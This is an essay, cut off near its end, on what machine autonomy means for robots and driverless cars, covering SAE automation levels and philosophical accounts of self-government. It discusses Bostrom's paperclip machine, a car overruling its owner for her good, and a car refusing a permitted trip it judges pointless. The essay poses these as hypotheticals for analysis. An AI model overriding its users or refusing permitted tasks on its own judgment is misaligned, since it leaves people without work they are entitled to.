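# Machine autonomy in robots and cars: what it means and why people value it

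## What does it mean to call a robot or a car autonomous?

Machine autonomy is, roughly, a machine's ability to do its work without a person directing or watching it. Companies, engineers and journalists call vacuum cleaners, drones, spacecraft and cars "autonomous", and they usually mean it as praise. The word comes from politics and moral philosophy, where it describes cities and people that govern themselves, and it gained further meanings when engineers adopted it. Computer scientists have argued about "autonomous systems" since the 1990s, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), and they still have no agreed definition.

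The word "autonomy" combines the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "law". The Oxford Dictionary of English, quoted in Omicini's lecture notes *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems* (2018), derives it from *autonomos*, "having its own laws", and dates its arrival in English to the early seventeenth century. A Greek city was autonomous when it made its own laws instead of taking them from another power. The dictionary lists both self-government and freedom from external control as meanings, and the matching Oxford thesaurus adds self-sufficiency. All three ideas come up when people talk about machines.

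### Three senses of the word

*Independence from human direction* means a machine acts without a person steering or instructing it from moment to moment. *Reliable unsupervised operation* means a machine can do its task well enough that nobody needs to watch it. *Self-government* means a machine sets or endorses its own goals or principles, as philosophers say autonomous people do.

A robot vacuum cleaner takes over its owner's job of directing when and where to vacuum, as Baker, Wojcik and Phillips point out in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025). It is autonomous because of this independence from human direction, not because it vacuums, which an ordinary vacuum cleaner also does. Independence doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish the floor. A robot that gets stuck under the sofa every afternoon is as independent as one that never does, but its owner cannot leave the house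 and count on a clean carpet. Neither robot has any say in whether clean carpets are worth having, because the manufacturer built it, and the owner bought it, to clean them.

The same distinctions apply to a driverless taxi. It has a good deal of independence, because nobody in the car steers or brakes. Its reliability depends on whether it can cope with situations such as a flooded underpass or a police officer's hand signals when nobody is standing by to help. To be self-governing, it would have to decide for itself what its driving was for, and be able to give up carrying passengers in favour of something else.

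Present machines do not choose their own goals. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown*, people set the goals and rules for "autonomous" systems in general, and the systems then pursue their tasks flexibly. Some researchers distinguish weak from strong autonomy. In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a weakly autonomous agent chooses the means to goals that others give it, while a strongly autonomous one can also define its own goals and values and revise the standards by which it judges them. The paper treats the two as ends of a continuous spectrum, which is harder to accept, because a self-driving taxi can become much better at choosing lanes, gaps and detours without coming any closer to choosing its own goals.

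Some robots fall in between. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, describe experimental robots whose programmers give them only a very general aim, such as curiosity. These robots discover and select specific goals as they explore, but the programmers still supply the criterion for which goals count as more interesting. Pianca and Santucci reserve "full autonomy" for an agent that develops its own *final goals*, the things it pursues for their own sake and by which its other choices are judged. They connect this with Kant, for whom an autonomous will is "a law to itself".

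### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

The two senses of "autonomous" that engineers use most are also the two they most often confuse. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish them in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, where the first "myth" is that autonomy is a single thing that everyone understands. They separate *self-sufficiency*, an entity's ability to take care of itself, from *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. French speakers use the first sense when they call someone who can live without help *autonome*. The second sense is the one used in "autonomous region", for a political district. For machines, self-sufficiency means operating reliably without supervision, and self-directedness means being independent of human direction.

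The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their operators let them do. NASA had given them advanced capabilities for acting without instructions, but it did not fully trust those capabilities, and a failure would have been very expensive. A sizeable team of engineers therefore directed the rovers in detail.

A household thermostat has both qualities, within a very narrow task. It keeps the room at the chosen temperature, and nobody tells it when to switch the heating on. But Bradshaw and colleagues note that it may lose its calibration, or that somebody may want to use it as an outdoor sensor in the Antarctic cold, which it wasn't designed for. In either case, it could keep switching without anyone directing it but no longer do its job properly. It would then be self-directed but not self-sufficient, the reverse of the rover.

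Both examples also show that neither quality depends on the machine alone. Self-directedness depends on what people permit, so NASA could have made a rover more self-directed by changing its own policy and leaving the rover's software alone. Self-sufficiency depends on the task and the surroundings, so the thermostat loses it when moved to another house. This is why Bradshaw and colleagues call "autonomous system" a misnomer, strictly speaking: no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation. They also chart the two qualities against each other to show what goes wrong when people give a machine more or less freedom than its abilities justify, though that concerns safety more than definition.

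*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the degree of autonomy that people grant a system from how reliably the system exercises it. A system may have broad permissions but do badly at long tasks, or be highly capable but work under close supervision. Definitions of autonomy differ in a similar way. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), roboticists broadly understand autonomy as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. That paper builds on the robotics definition but treats autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent is meant to operate without its user's involvement. If a cautious company built a very able robot but required its owner to approve every move, the robot would be highly autonomous under the roboticists' definition but have little autonomy under the paper's.

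Self-sufficiency and self-directedness do not cover every sense of autonomy. Some computer scientists, among them Michael Luck and colleagues, hold that an agent is autonomous only if it generates its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues read this as a view of autonomy as self-sufficiency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on how people assign causes when AI systems are involved, adopts their distinction but puts goal generation under self-directedness. Since careful authors can put goal generation under either term, it probably fits neither. A rover that needs no help and takes no orders may still be pursuing a goal that somebody else chose, so choosing one's own goals needs a separate name, self-government.

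### Autonomous about what, and from whom?

People say that a taxi "is autonomous" as they might say that it is yellow. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, think the grammar misleads. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had already argued that autonomy is a relational concept, and the two later put the relation into a formula with three places:

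> x is autonomous about μ with respect to y.

Here x is the agent, μ is the matter at issue, such as a goal, and y is another party that x might depend on for μ. A statement that omits μ or y is incomplete, just as "Anna is taller" is. The other party need not be a person. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) allow an agent to be autonomous from its environment as well as from other agents, for a given goal and a given resource it needs. If it is not autonomous in one of these respects, it is dependent in that respect. A robot vacuum cleaner may depend on nobody for its path across the room but still depend entirely on the household for electricity.

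A driverless taxi is autonomous with respect to its passenger about the route, since the passenger need not know the streets, but not about the destination, which the passenger chose. The company that runs the fleet puts the car into service, takes it out again, and authorises each trip, and it may select the route as part of that authorisation. The taxi is not autonomous with respect to the company about these matters. It is normally autonomous with respect to both the passenger and the company only in moment-to-moment driving, such as braking for a cyclist or picking a gap in traffic. Whether someone calls the taxi autonomous therefore depends on which of these relations they have in mind.

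How much an agent may decide also depends on how the client words the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, contrast closed delegation, in which the client specifies the task completely, with open delegation, in which the client asks only for a result and leaves the plan to the agent. They call the decisions left to the agent its *discretion*. Drawing a path on a map for the vacuum cleaner is closed delegation, while asking it for a clean kitchen is open delegation. An even looser instruction is to clean when the floor needs it, which also leaves the robot to determine when that is. Falcone and Castelfranchi think people have a good reason to delegate openly, because the client often lacks the local, current knowledge that the job requires. A passenger, for example, could not list in advance every parked van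 between the station and the hotel. However, an agent with more discretion is more likely to do something the client did not expect.

An agent with this discretion is still answerable to the people it serves. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) uses a different test, which is whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent, meaning a revocable authorisation that states what it may do on their behalf. An agent under a mandate is "delegated", and one without a mandate is "autonomous". A self-driving taxi in service would be a delegated agent on this test, no matter how well it drove. But Ferreira's autonomous agent need not govern itself in the philosophers' sense, because its goals may originally have come from outside.

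### Why the engineers' standard avoids the word

The standard vocabulary for driving automation avoids the term "autonomous". SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, publishes this vocabulary as J3016, currently titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The International Organization for Standardization issues a technically equivalent version under the same title (ISO/SAE, 2021), and a catalogue of standards lists that version as "to be revised".

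According to SAE International, researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Ability and authority are close to the two qualities that Bradshaw and colleagues separate. People later broadened the word to cover everything a system does, until it meant little more than "automated". Some people now use it only for cars that could drive anywhere, others use it for any car with some driving automation, and some American states have their own legal definitions.

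SAE International objects to this loose usage mainly because it hides whether a car depends on others. A car may need to communicate or cooperate with outside parties for important functions, such as gathering data, and SAE International prefers to call such a car "cooperative". It accepts that a driving system could rightly be called autonomous if it performed all its functions independently and self-sufficiently. In terms of the relational formula, its objection is that people who say "autonomous" leave out the y.

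A further reason is that lawyers use "autonomy" for the capacity to govern oneself, and SAE International holds that even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The point about commands is stronger, because it bears directly on who sets a system's goals. Running on algorithms is a fact about how a system works, and some philosophers would want an argument before concluding anything about self-government from it.

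*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of courses at Stanford University, defines robot autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and act to achieve its objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. The book's pictures of autonomous robots include a Waymo car, a delivery robot and a drone that follows its owner.

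They explain the capacity as a cycle in which the robot senses its surroundings, estimates where it is and what is around it, chooses what to do, moves, and senses again. In their example of a four-rotor drone, the parts of this cycle run at the same time but at different speeds. Software detects objects in about 30 camera images a second and updates the map about twice a second, a planner revises the path ten times a second, and a flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second. No operator could give instructions at that pace, so in this respect the drone does act "without direct external guidance".

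The textbook's definition is broader than SAE International's, mostly because of the word "direct". Suppose a driverless taxi stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over. A distant employee looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. SAE International calls this *remote assistance*, because the person supplies information or advice while the vehicle still does the driving. (In *remote driving*, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates, which is not driving automation.) The employee did not guide the car's movements, so the taxi plausibly remains autonomous under the textbook's definition. If it depends on such help for important functions, SAE International would call it cooperative. The textbook's definition also mentions the robot's objectives without specifying who set them. That is reasonable in a book for people who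 build robots and already know, but it leaves out much of what a passenger or a judge needs to know.

SAE International defines automation as the use of devices, however simple or sophisticated, to replace human labour. Gammelli and colleagues use the word in a fairly similar way, and count autonomy as the part of automation in which a machine must make decisions in surroundings that nobody has arranged for it. A welding robot corrects its own movements, but engineers have built the factory around it so that few surprises occur. Pianca and Santucci go further, treating automatic and autonomous systems as distinct, perhaps even opposite. Their example of a merely automatic machine is the driverless subway.

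### Levels, operating conditions and fallback

SAE International replaces the single word "autonomous" with a set of questions about who does what. It first defines the driving task, which includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. Deciding whether, when and where to travel is not part of this task. Even a car that does all of the driving therefore takes over only after somebody has decided on the journey.

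A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as particular roads, weather, speeds or times of day. For example, a driverless vehicle may work only on a single military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. *Fallback* is the response when the system cannot keep driving because something has failed or the car is leaving its operational design domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

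With these terms SAE International distinguishes six levels.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who provides the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | A person | A person | No design limit |
| 1, driver assistance | A person, while the system either steers or controls speed | A person | Within its operational design domain |
| 2, partial automation | A person, who watches the road while the system steers and controls speed | A person | Within its operational design domain |
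| 3, conditional automation | The system | A person, when the system requests it | Within its operational design domain |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system | Within its operational design domain |
| 5, full automation | The system | The system | Wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

From Level 3 upwards, the equipment counts as an *automated driving system* because it performs the whole driving task for a sustained period. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in not relying on a person for fallback. When a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 taxi with a failing component switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help without relying on anyone inside. Level 5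 differs from Level 4 in having an unlimited operational design domain, so a taxi that works in only one city is at Level 4 even if it has no steering wheel.

SAE International uses the level numbers only as names for different divisions of labour, not as grades. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on closed tracks with barriers on both sides. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. The shuttles are also very similar to the subway that Pianca and Santucci call merely automatic, so "high automation" implies little about the decisions a machine has to make.

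A level also does not certify that a system drives well. The manufacturer assigns the level according to the roles it designed the system for, and SAE International does not think any set of tests could conclusively determine it. A Level 4 system is still at Level 4 when a company tests it with an employee at the wheel, ready to intervene. Similarly, a Level 3 car stays at Level 3 if the person in the driver's seat improperly falls asleep, and that person is still supposed to take over.

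## Could a robot or a car govern itself?

No driverless car governs itself today, as SAE International acknowledges in its standard. Philosophers disagree about whether a future machine could, partly because they disagree about what self-government requires.

### Giving oneself the law

The best-known account comes from Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 described autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law", where a law is a general principle for deciding what to do. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because she holds honesty as a principle acts autonomously in this sense. If she does it only because she fears losing customers, something other than her own reason determines what she does. Doing whatever one likes isn't autonomy either, since an autonomous choice needs a reason. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, takes from Kant the idea of deciding for oneself what goal or principle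 to act on. His example is an agent that decides to devote itself to gaining knowledge or bringing about justice.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin has a less demanding definition of autonomy, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. He defines it as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them in the light of higher-order values. A woman who took up her mother's trade without much thought can be autonomous in this sense if she later thinks it over and approves. Somebody has to give a machine its first goals, but on Dworkin's definition that alone doesn't rule out self-government.

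On either account, a machine needs more than the ability to correct itself. *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* distinguishes *self-regulating* from *self-law-making*, and argues that loose use of "autonomous" has left robotics without a concept it needs to tell them apart. A thermostat regulates itself under a rule it did not make. Having options isn't enough either. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) emphasises the possibility of doing otherwise as a requirement of free will. A taxi that can take either of two streets might have that possibility in some sense, but still be unable to decide what its driving is for.

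Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate what would be enough for self-government with an imagined soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, examines his aims, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. People find this story easy to believe about a human. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone could tell a similar story about a robot, such as one that got bored with factory work and took up mathematics.

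### Boden's three aspects of control

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1993) started from two conflicting intuitions. An ant's crooked path across rough ground may be only a series of reactions to obstacles, and a creature directed by its surroundings in this way does not seem autonomous. But a robot that carries out a plan someone wrote in advance seems like a puppet, even though its instructions are inside it. Boden therefore treats autonomy as a matter of degree, with three aspects.

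One aspect of autonomy is how far an agent's own past has shaped the mechanisms that control its behaviour. A creature that only reacts to its present surroundings ranks low. Two identical robots that come to behave differently because of their different experiences rank higher.

Another is how far those mechanisms are self-generated rather than imposed from outside. Boden's main example is Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours, and moves towards the middle of the group around it. The resulting flock can split around an obstacle and re-form on the far side, although none of the rules is about the flock as a whole.

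The remaining aspect is how far the agent can reflect on the mechanisms that control it and selectively change them. Boden thought insect-like robots were little help in understanding this. She found better models in older AI programs that represented their plans explicitly and worked on them at several levels.

She gives no numerical scale, but a thermostat, a present driverless car and an adult person would come out roughly like this:

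| | Shaped by its own history | Self-generated mechanisms | Can reflect on and revise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | None | None |
| Driverless car | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Very low |
| Person | High | High | Moderate to high |

There is little doubt about the thermostat's scores, though one that learns when the household is at home would get some credit for history. The car's history score depends on whether the fleet's past counts as the car's own. If a company trains its driving software on recordings from the whole fleet and then installs the same version in every vehicle, the fleet's past has shaped the software a great deal, but any one car's past has hardly affected it.

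The car's score for self-generated mechanisms is the most debatable. Engineers who train a neural network don't write the internal patterns it uses to sort camera images. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, describes a network that had learned to recognise pictures of cars. When researchers altered some of these pictures too slightly for people to notice, the network classified them as "not cars". Nobody had intended it to sort pictures that way. However, the engineers did choose the training data and the objective, so one could equally credit them with the mechanism. Wheeler also points out that slime moulds and certain chemical reactions organise themselves, which suggests that self-organisation alone is little evidence of agency.

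I expect less dispute about the car's ability to reflect. It can discard a path and compute another, but it does not reconsider the standards it uses to rank paths. The person's score is less certain than it looks, because Boden deliberately sets aside evidence, from Freud to social psychology, that conscious thought guides people less than they like to think.

### A life-plan of one's own

A taxi could score well in all three columns by learning from its own trips, developing driving habits that no engineer foresaw, and inspecting and improving those habits. It may still only be getting better at carrying passengers.

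Wheeler finds roughly this gap in Boden's account. He accepts her three aspects but thinks a fully autonomous agent must also arrive at its own life-plan and adapt it in light of experience and evidence. He puts self-driving cars in a milder category of systems to which people hand over significant control within a limited domain.

Requiring a life-plan raises two old problems: what makes a plan the agent's own, and whether making one takes consciousness. Wheeler suggests asking the easier question of whether a machine could adopt new *pro-attitudes*, meaning desires, values and beliefs that express approval or preference. He cites a proposal by Niker, Reiner and Felsen that the human brain adopts them by Bayesian inference, which adjusts the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. AI researchers have long used this method, so Wheeler thinks it might offer a way to build machines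 that revise their values.

Bayesian inference could lead a car to conclude that children are likely to run into a particular street at three o'clock, but to conclude that it should slow down, the car must already give weight to the children's safety. More evidence improves its estimate of the danger, but it's much less clear how evidence alone could lead it to give weight to their safety.

### Does a robot that recharges itself have its own goal?

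Another approach is to ask what could make a goal belong to a machine, even if the machine never chose it. Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, Philosophy and the Problems of Autonomy*, thinks that roboticists and philosophers cannot debate autonomy straightforwardly while roboticists use the word to mean doing tasks alone and philosophers use it to mean choosing goals. He proposes the *ownership* of goals as common ground. In his view, a goal belongs to a system when it arises from the processes by which the system's body continually keeps itself stable.

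Biologists call this kind of stability *homeostasis*. A mammal keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, and dies if it fails. *Autonomy* (2007), a blog post about Haselager's paper, applies the idea to a robot that regulates its own level of energy. In a way, such a robot has a goal of its own, because its success or failure depends on meeting that goal, even though it is not free to ignore it.

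A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock when its battery runs low is a good test of the proposal. The proposal has some appeal here because recharging keeps the robot itself going, whereas the thermostat only keeps a room warm for somebody else. The robot did not choose to need electricity, but that is no objection, since people do not choose to need food either.

But the robot has much less at stake than the animal. If its battery goes flat under the sofa, the owner can dock it a week later and it will clean as before, whereas an animal that has starved to death cannot be revived with food. The manufacturer also added docking so that the robot could finish the carpet, which makes recharging look like a step towards the household's goal.

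A stricter biological idea, *autopoiesis*, might address the first of these difficulties. Wheeler describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces and maintains the boundary that makes it a single system. A living cell, for example, builds its own membrane. The vacuum cleaner neither makes nor repairs its casing, so it would not qualify.

Researchers can also reduce the designer's part by letting control systems evolve. Boden describes simulated robots that started out with eyes and whiskers. If the task didn't require whiskers, their links to the robot's artificial brain could disappear over the generations, and the eyes could take over the units the whiskers had used, without any programmer planning the change. An evolved recharging robot's *mechanism* would therefore arguably be more its own than the vacuum cleaner's is, although the experimenters would normally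 still have set the task by which the robots succeed or fail.

Even if Haselager is right about ownership, his account covers only goals of self-maintenance. An electric taxi that keeps its battery charged and cool might own the goal of staying in working order. That wouldn't make taking someone to the airport its own goal, or bring it any closer to being able to give that goal up.

### Values that somebody built in

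Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might not be autonomous even if it had everything on the philosophers' list, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to examine and endorse its values, because of how it came to have those values.

They rely on a thought experiment by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly remove Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now psychologically alike in the relevant ways. If he is right, approving of your life on reflection isn't enough to make you autonomous, because the brainwashers also fixed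 the standards by which Beth reflects.

Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position. It may learn a lot that its makers did not foresee, but without an initial objective, such as a reward to maximise, it would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn. Its makers supply this objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it.

The obvious objection is that genes and upbringing do the same to people. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering resembles brainwashing more than it resembles growing up. I don't find this fully convincing, because the brainwashers destroyed values that Beth had thought through, while a new robot has none to destroy. Mele extends his argument to agents that someone creates with values they cannot shed, and Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of such values need not be an agent. But then evolution could also be a source,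 and a person who cannot stop caring about pain would have the same kind of built-in value.

Two works from 2026 give less weight to origins. *Artificial Persons* uses John Rawls's theory of the person to argue that an AI system exercises rational autonomy if it can state its ends, defend them and revise them on reasonable grounds, even if it is not sentient. Under Ferreira's mandate test, origins do not matter at all. An agent whose builder keeps no authority over it is autonomous "from its first step", even if it pursues a fixed, pointless task forever.

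Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is strongest if a robot cannot abandon its original objective. They largely assume this, but Totschnig disputes it for machines with a general understanding of the world.

### Could a rational machine change its final goal?

Totschnig's opponents include Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, who have written about the long-term risks of AI. They hold that a rational machine would keep its final goal permanently. He calls their reasoning the *finality argument*:

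1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal. Without one, it would do nothing or act arbitrarily.
2. It judges every action by how well that action serves its current final goal. This includes the action of changing the goal.
3. Changing the goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it.
4. Therefore, a rational agent never changes its final goal.

Bostrom illustrates the conclusion with a superintelligent machine whose makers tell it to produce paper clips. It keeps making them until it has turned the whole universe into paper clips.

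People sometimes change their deepest aims, like the mercenary who became an activist. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left humans with many competing drives, so they never had a single final goal. They also warn against assuming that a machine would find a goal absurd just because humans do. Totschnig grants that these replies have some force, but thinks his opponents make the opposite mistake of picturing future AI as a present-day computer program. The philosopher Pär Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's paper, wonders whether people should be looking for the right human self-image to project onto AI at all.

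Totschnig mainly disputes an assumption behind the whole argument, that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. He argues that the assumption fails for a machine that keeps learning about the world in general, because what a goal means and whether it is valid both depend on what the agent understands. Self-driving cars seem to support the assumption, because engineers could program the same car to drive safely or to knock over every stop sign in the area.

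Totschnig first questions whether a goal's meaning can stay fixed. If the paper-clip machine used up all the paper and all the people, it is unclear whether the objects it made would still be paper clips. Specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes would not settle the matter for good, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, and theories change. Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to drop the task or work out what the person giving the order would have wanted. Totschnig concludes that no goal is ever completely "well-defined", contrary to the first premise, and that a machine reinterpreting its goal is in practice deciding what the goal will be.

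This shows that the machine may be hard to predict, but I doubt it shows that the machine governs itself. A taxi driver who learns that "the station" means a different entrance on Sundays understands the passenger's instruction better, but she hasn't chosen a new destination.

Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it given the values it recognised. He adds that this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

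I think the best reply is that understanding a justification is different from being moved by it. An anthropologist can explain why a community forbids a certain food and go on eating it. A machine might likewise know everything philosophers have written about justification, judge its goal to be groundless, and still select whichever action yields the most paper clips. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* allows for such a machine, since it holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. To rule it out, Totschnig has to assume that the machine is already disposed to act only on goals it considers justified. Kantians may accept this assumption because they think reason can move an agent by itself, but followers of David Hume won't, because they think reason needs a prior desire to work on.

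Totschnig therefore overstates his case when he calls the validity argument incontrovertible. But his stated thesis is only that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous AI. For that, it is enough that somebody could build a machine that cares whether its goals are justified, even if not every intelligent machine would revise its goals. He does not think a self-driving car could be such a machine, because it cannot learn about anything beyond road traffic.

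Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, objects to both sides in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She points out that no machine can have a perfect model of the world, so a machine might change its *utility function*, the measure it uses to score outcomes, by taking an action whose effects it failed to predict. She adds that not all AI programs maximise something. Planning programs often aim to reach a particular state, so one of them could stop when there were enough paper clips. These are good reasons to doubt the fourth line of the finality argument as a prediction about real machines. However, a machine does not govern itself when its goal changes by accident, just as a person does not when a head injury changes their character.

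Dennis also denies that a fixed goal rules out full autonomy. She imagines a machine that serves humanity, makes paper clips while people need them, and then moves on to something more useful. Most people would probably call it autonomous. It isn't autonomous by Totschnig's standard, because it has no choice about serving humanity. It could be by Dworkin's, because an agent may reflect on a goal it has always had and decide to keep it. But the machine would have to be capable of that reflection, and its ability to switch tasks as people's needs change doesn't guarantee that it is.

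### Tools or members of the moral community?

Some philosophers think that debates like this one take the word "autonomous" too literally. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, describe robots as tools and sort tools into six forms by what the human body still contributes. With handcraft tools such as a hand axe, a person supplies the energy, the movement and the purpose. Machines and automats supply the energy and do some of the routine work, while people still solve problems, set aims and monitor the work.

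The fourth form, *embedded technical autonomy*, covers devices that can solve some unexpected problems for ends that people have set. A taxi that finds its way around a closed road would presumably qualify. In the fifth, *technical semi-autonomy*, the device also sets some of its own aims under human monitoring. Funk and Coeckelbergh imagine a social robot whose user keeps forgetting his door key. The robot records this and, without being asked, starts playing memory games with him. The sixth form is full autonomy, where "tool" might no longer be the right word for the device. Funk and Coeckelbergh regard this form as science fiction, though not inconceivable, and put present social robots in the fourth and fifth forms.

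Like the curious robots of Pianca and Santucci, the door-key robot still works under a general aim people gave it, so calling it a tool seems fair. The scale measures how much human bodily activity a device reproduces, which makes it less helpful at the top. A robot with every human sense could still get all its goals from its owner, and a self-governing machine might have no human senses.

More importantly, Funk and Coeckelbergh point out that "autonomous" describes how a robot works, but when applied to a person it also implies something about how others ought to treat them. Someone who confuses the two uses may credit a machine with a moral standing that nobody has argued for.

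The reactive-attitudes account reverses this order and begins with how people respond. It builds on P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*. In what Strawson calls the *participant stance*, people feel resentment, gratitude, anger or love towards others and treat them as responsible members of the moral community. In the *objective stance*, such reactions are out of place, as they are towards something one merely manages or repairs. On this account, a machine counts as autonomous when members of the moral community respond to its actions with participant attitudes. *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023), which also discusses Strawson's essay, does not go that far, but it questions whether people's anger at machines is always really anger at the designers, and whether anger at the machine itself must be irrational.

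This account avoids difficult questions about a machine's inner workings. People don't settle those questions about one another before feeling grateful or resentful, either. But it lets machines qualify as autonomous very easily. People get angry at printers, and their anger doesn't make a printer govern itself. If only *appropriate* resentment counts, somebody has to explain what makes it appropriate, probably by mentioning the capacities that the account was meant to do without.

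Battaglia (2026) argues in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* that moral relationships require several of these capacities. Participants must be able to recognise others as moral equals, answer blame with a justification or remorse, and make shared norms their own. A person who cuts off a cyclist can answer the cyclist's resentment in this way, but a driverless taxi cannot. Battaglia holds that only persons can meet these conditions. Her argument is stronger for present machines than for all possible ones, because a machine that could justify its actions and accept criticism would have the capacities she requires.

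## Would a self-governing machine be worth having?

If somebody could build a machine that chose its own final goals, that power might be good for the machine, or for the people who own it and live around it. When people explain why they value self-government in one another, they mostly have in mind how it benefits the person who has it.

### Do the reasons for valuing autonomy in people carry over?

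Kant thought that autonomy gives people their dignity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Autonomy*, he saw a being without autonomy as at the mercy of natural causes, and a being that makes its own law as an end in itself. He extended this to every rational nature, so a machine that could really make its own law would have dignity too. That dignity would determine how people should treat the machine once it existed, but it would give nobody a reason to buy one. It would also make the machine awkward to own, because an owner who used it purely as transport would be wronging it.

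Autonomy also lets people direct their own lives. A man who leaves the family farm to become a mediocre violinist has a life he chose, and many people would count that in its favour even if his career goes badly. Philosophers who follow John Stuart Mill treat autonomy as "one of the elements of well-being", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025). This reason for valuing autonomy applies only to a machine whose existence can go well or badly for the machine itself, so a taxi for which nothing is good or bad would gain nothing by choosing its own work.

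Another reason is that adults are usually the best judges of their own good. This is why people object to paternalism, which means interfering with someone against her will for her own benefit. An owner who overrules her car rarely does so for the car's benefit, and if the car has no good of its own, she cannot be paternalistic towards it. But the car could be paternalistic towards her if it overruled her for her own good.

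A machine would therefore need a good of its own before its autonomy could matter for its sake. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers future machines that might qualify. They have *moral status*, meaning they matter morally for their own sake, perhaps because they are conscious or can feel pleasure and pain. They also have desires and are roughly as cognitively sophisticated as humans.

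Bales asks whether it would be right to design such machines to want only to serve. The servants he imagines are happy, never do anything wrong and could leave whenever they liked. He still thinks their makers would impair their autonomy, because all their desires would come from someone else's. Such a machine would want to vacuum only because a human wanted a clean room. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though she probably keeps some wishes of her own and the machine would have none.

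Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve. Such robots have been compared to labradors, which people bred to enjoy retrieving. Bales replies that a labrador wants plenty of things no human asked for, and often wants to keep fetching after its owner has had enough. Defenders can also say that the servant loses nothing, since it probably wouldn't exist otherwise. Bales answers with Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child is better off existing than not. The example shows that creating someone can wrong them without making them worse off, but whether it applies to the servants Bales discusses is less clear, because they, unlike the child, are not coerced.

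Even if Bales is right, his argument gives people a reason not to build willing servants with moral status, not a reason to build self-governing machines. They could also avoid the wrong by building machines without moral status. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a forum post, has the same gap. It opposes discrimination against sophisticated minds purely because of their *substrate*, the material they run on, but a rule against discrimination protects existing minds without requiring anyone to create more.

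### Two cars that refuse a trip

What a machine with its own goals would do differently matters more to its owner. If she asks her car to take her to the coast, it might refuse because its brakes are faulty. It might also refuse with working brakes and a full battery because it judges the trip pointless, since she went last week and it is raining.

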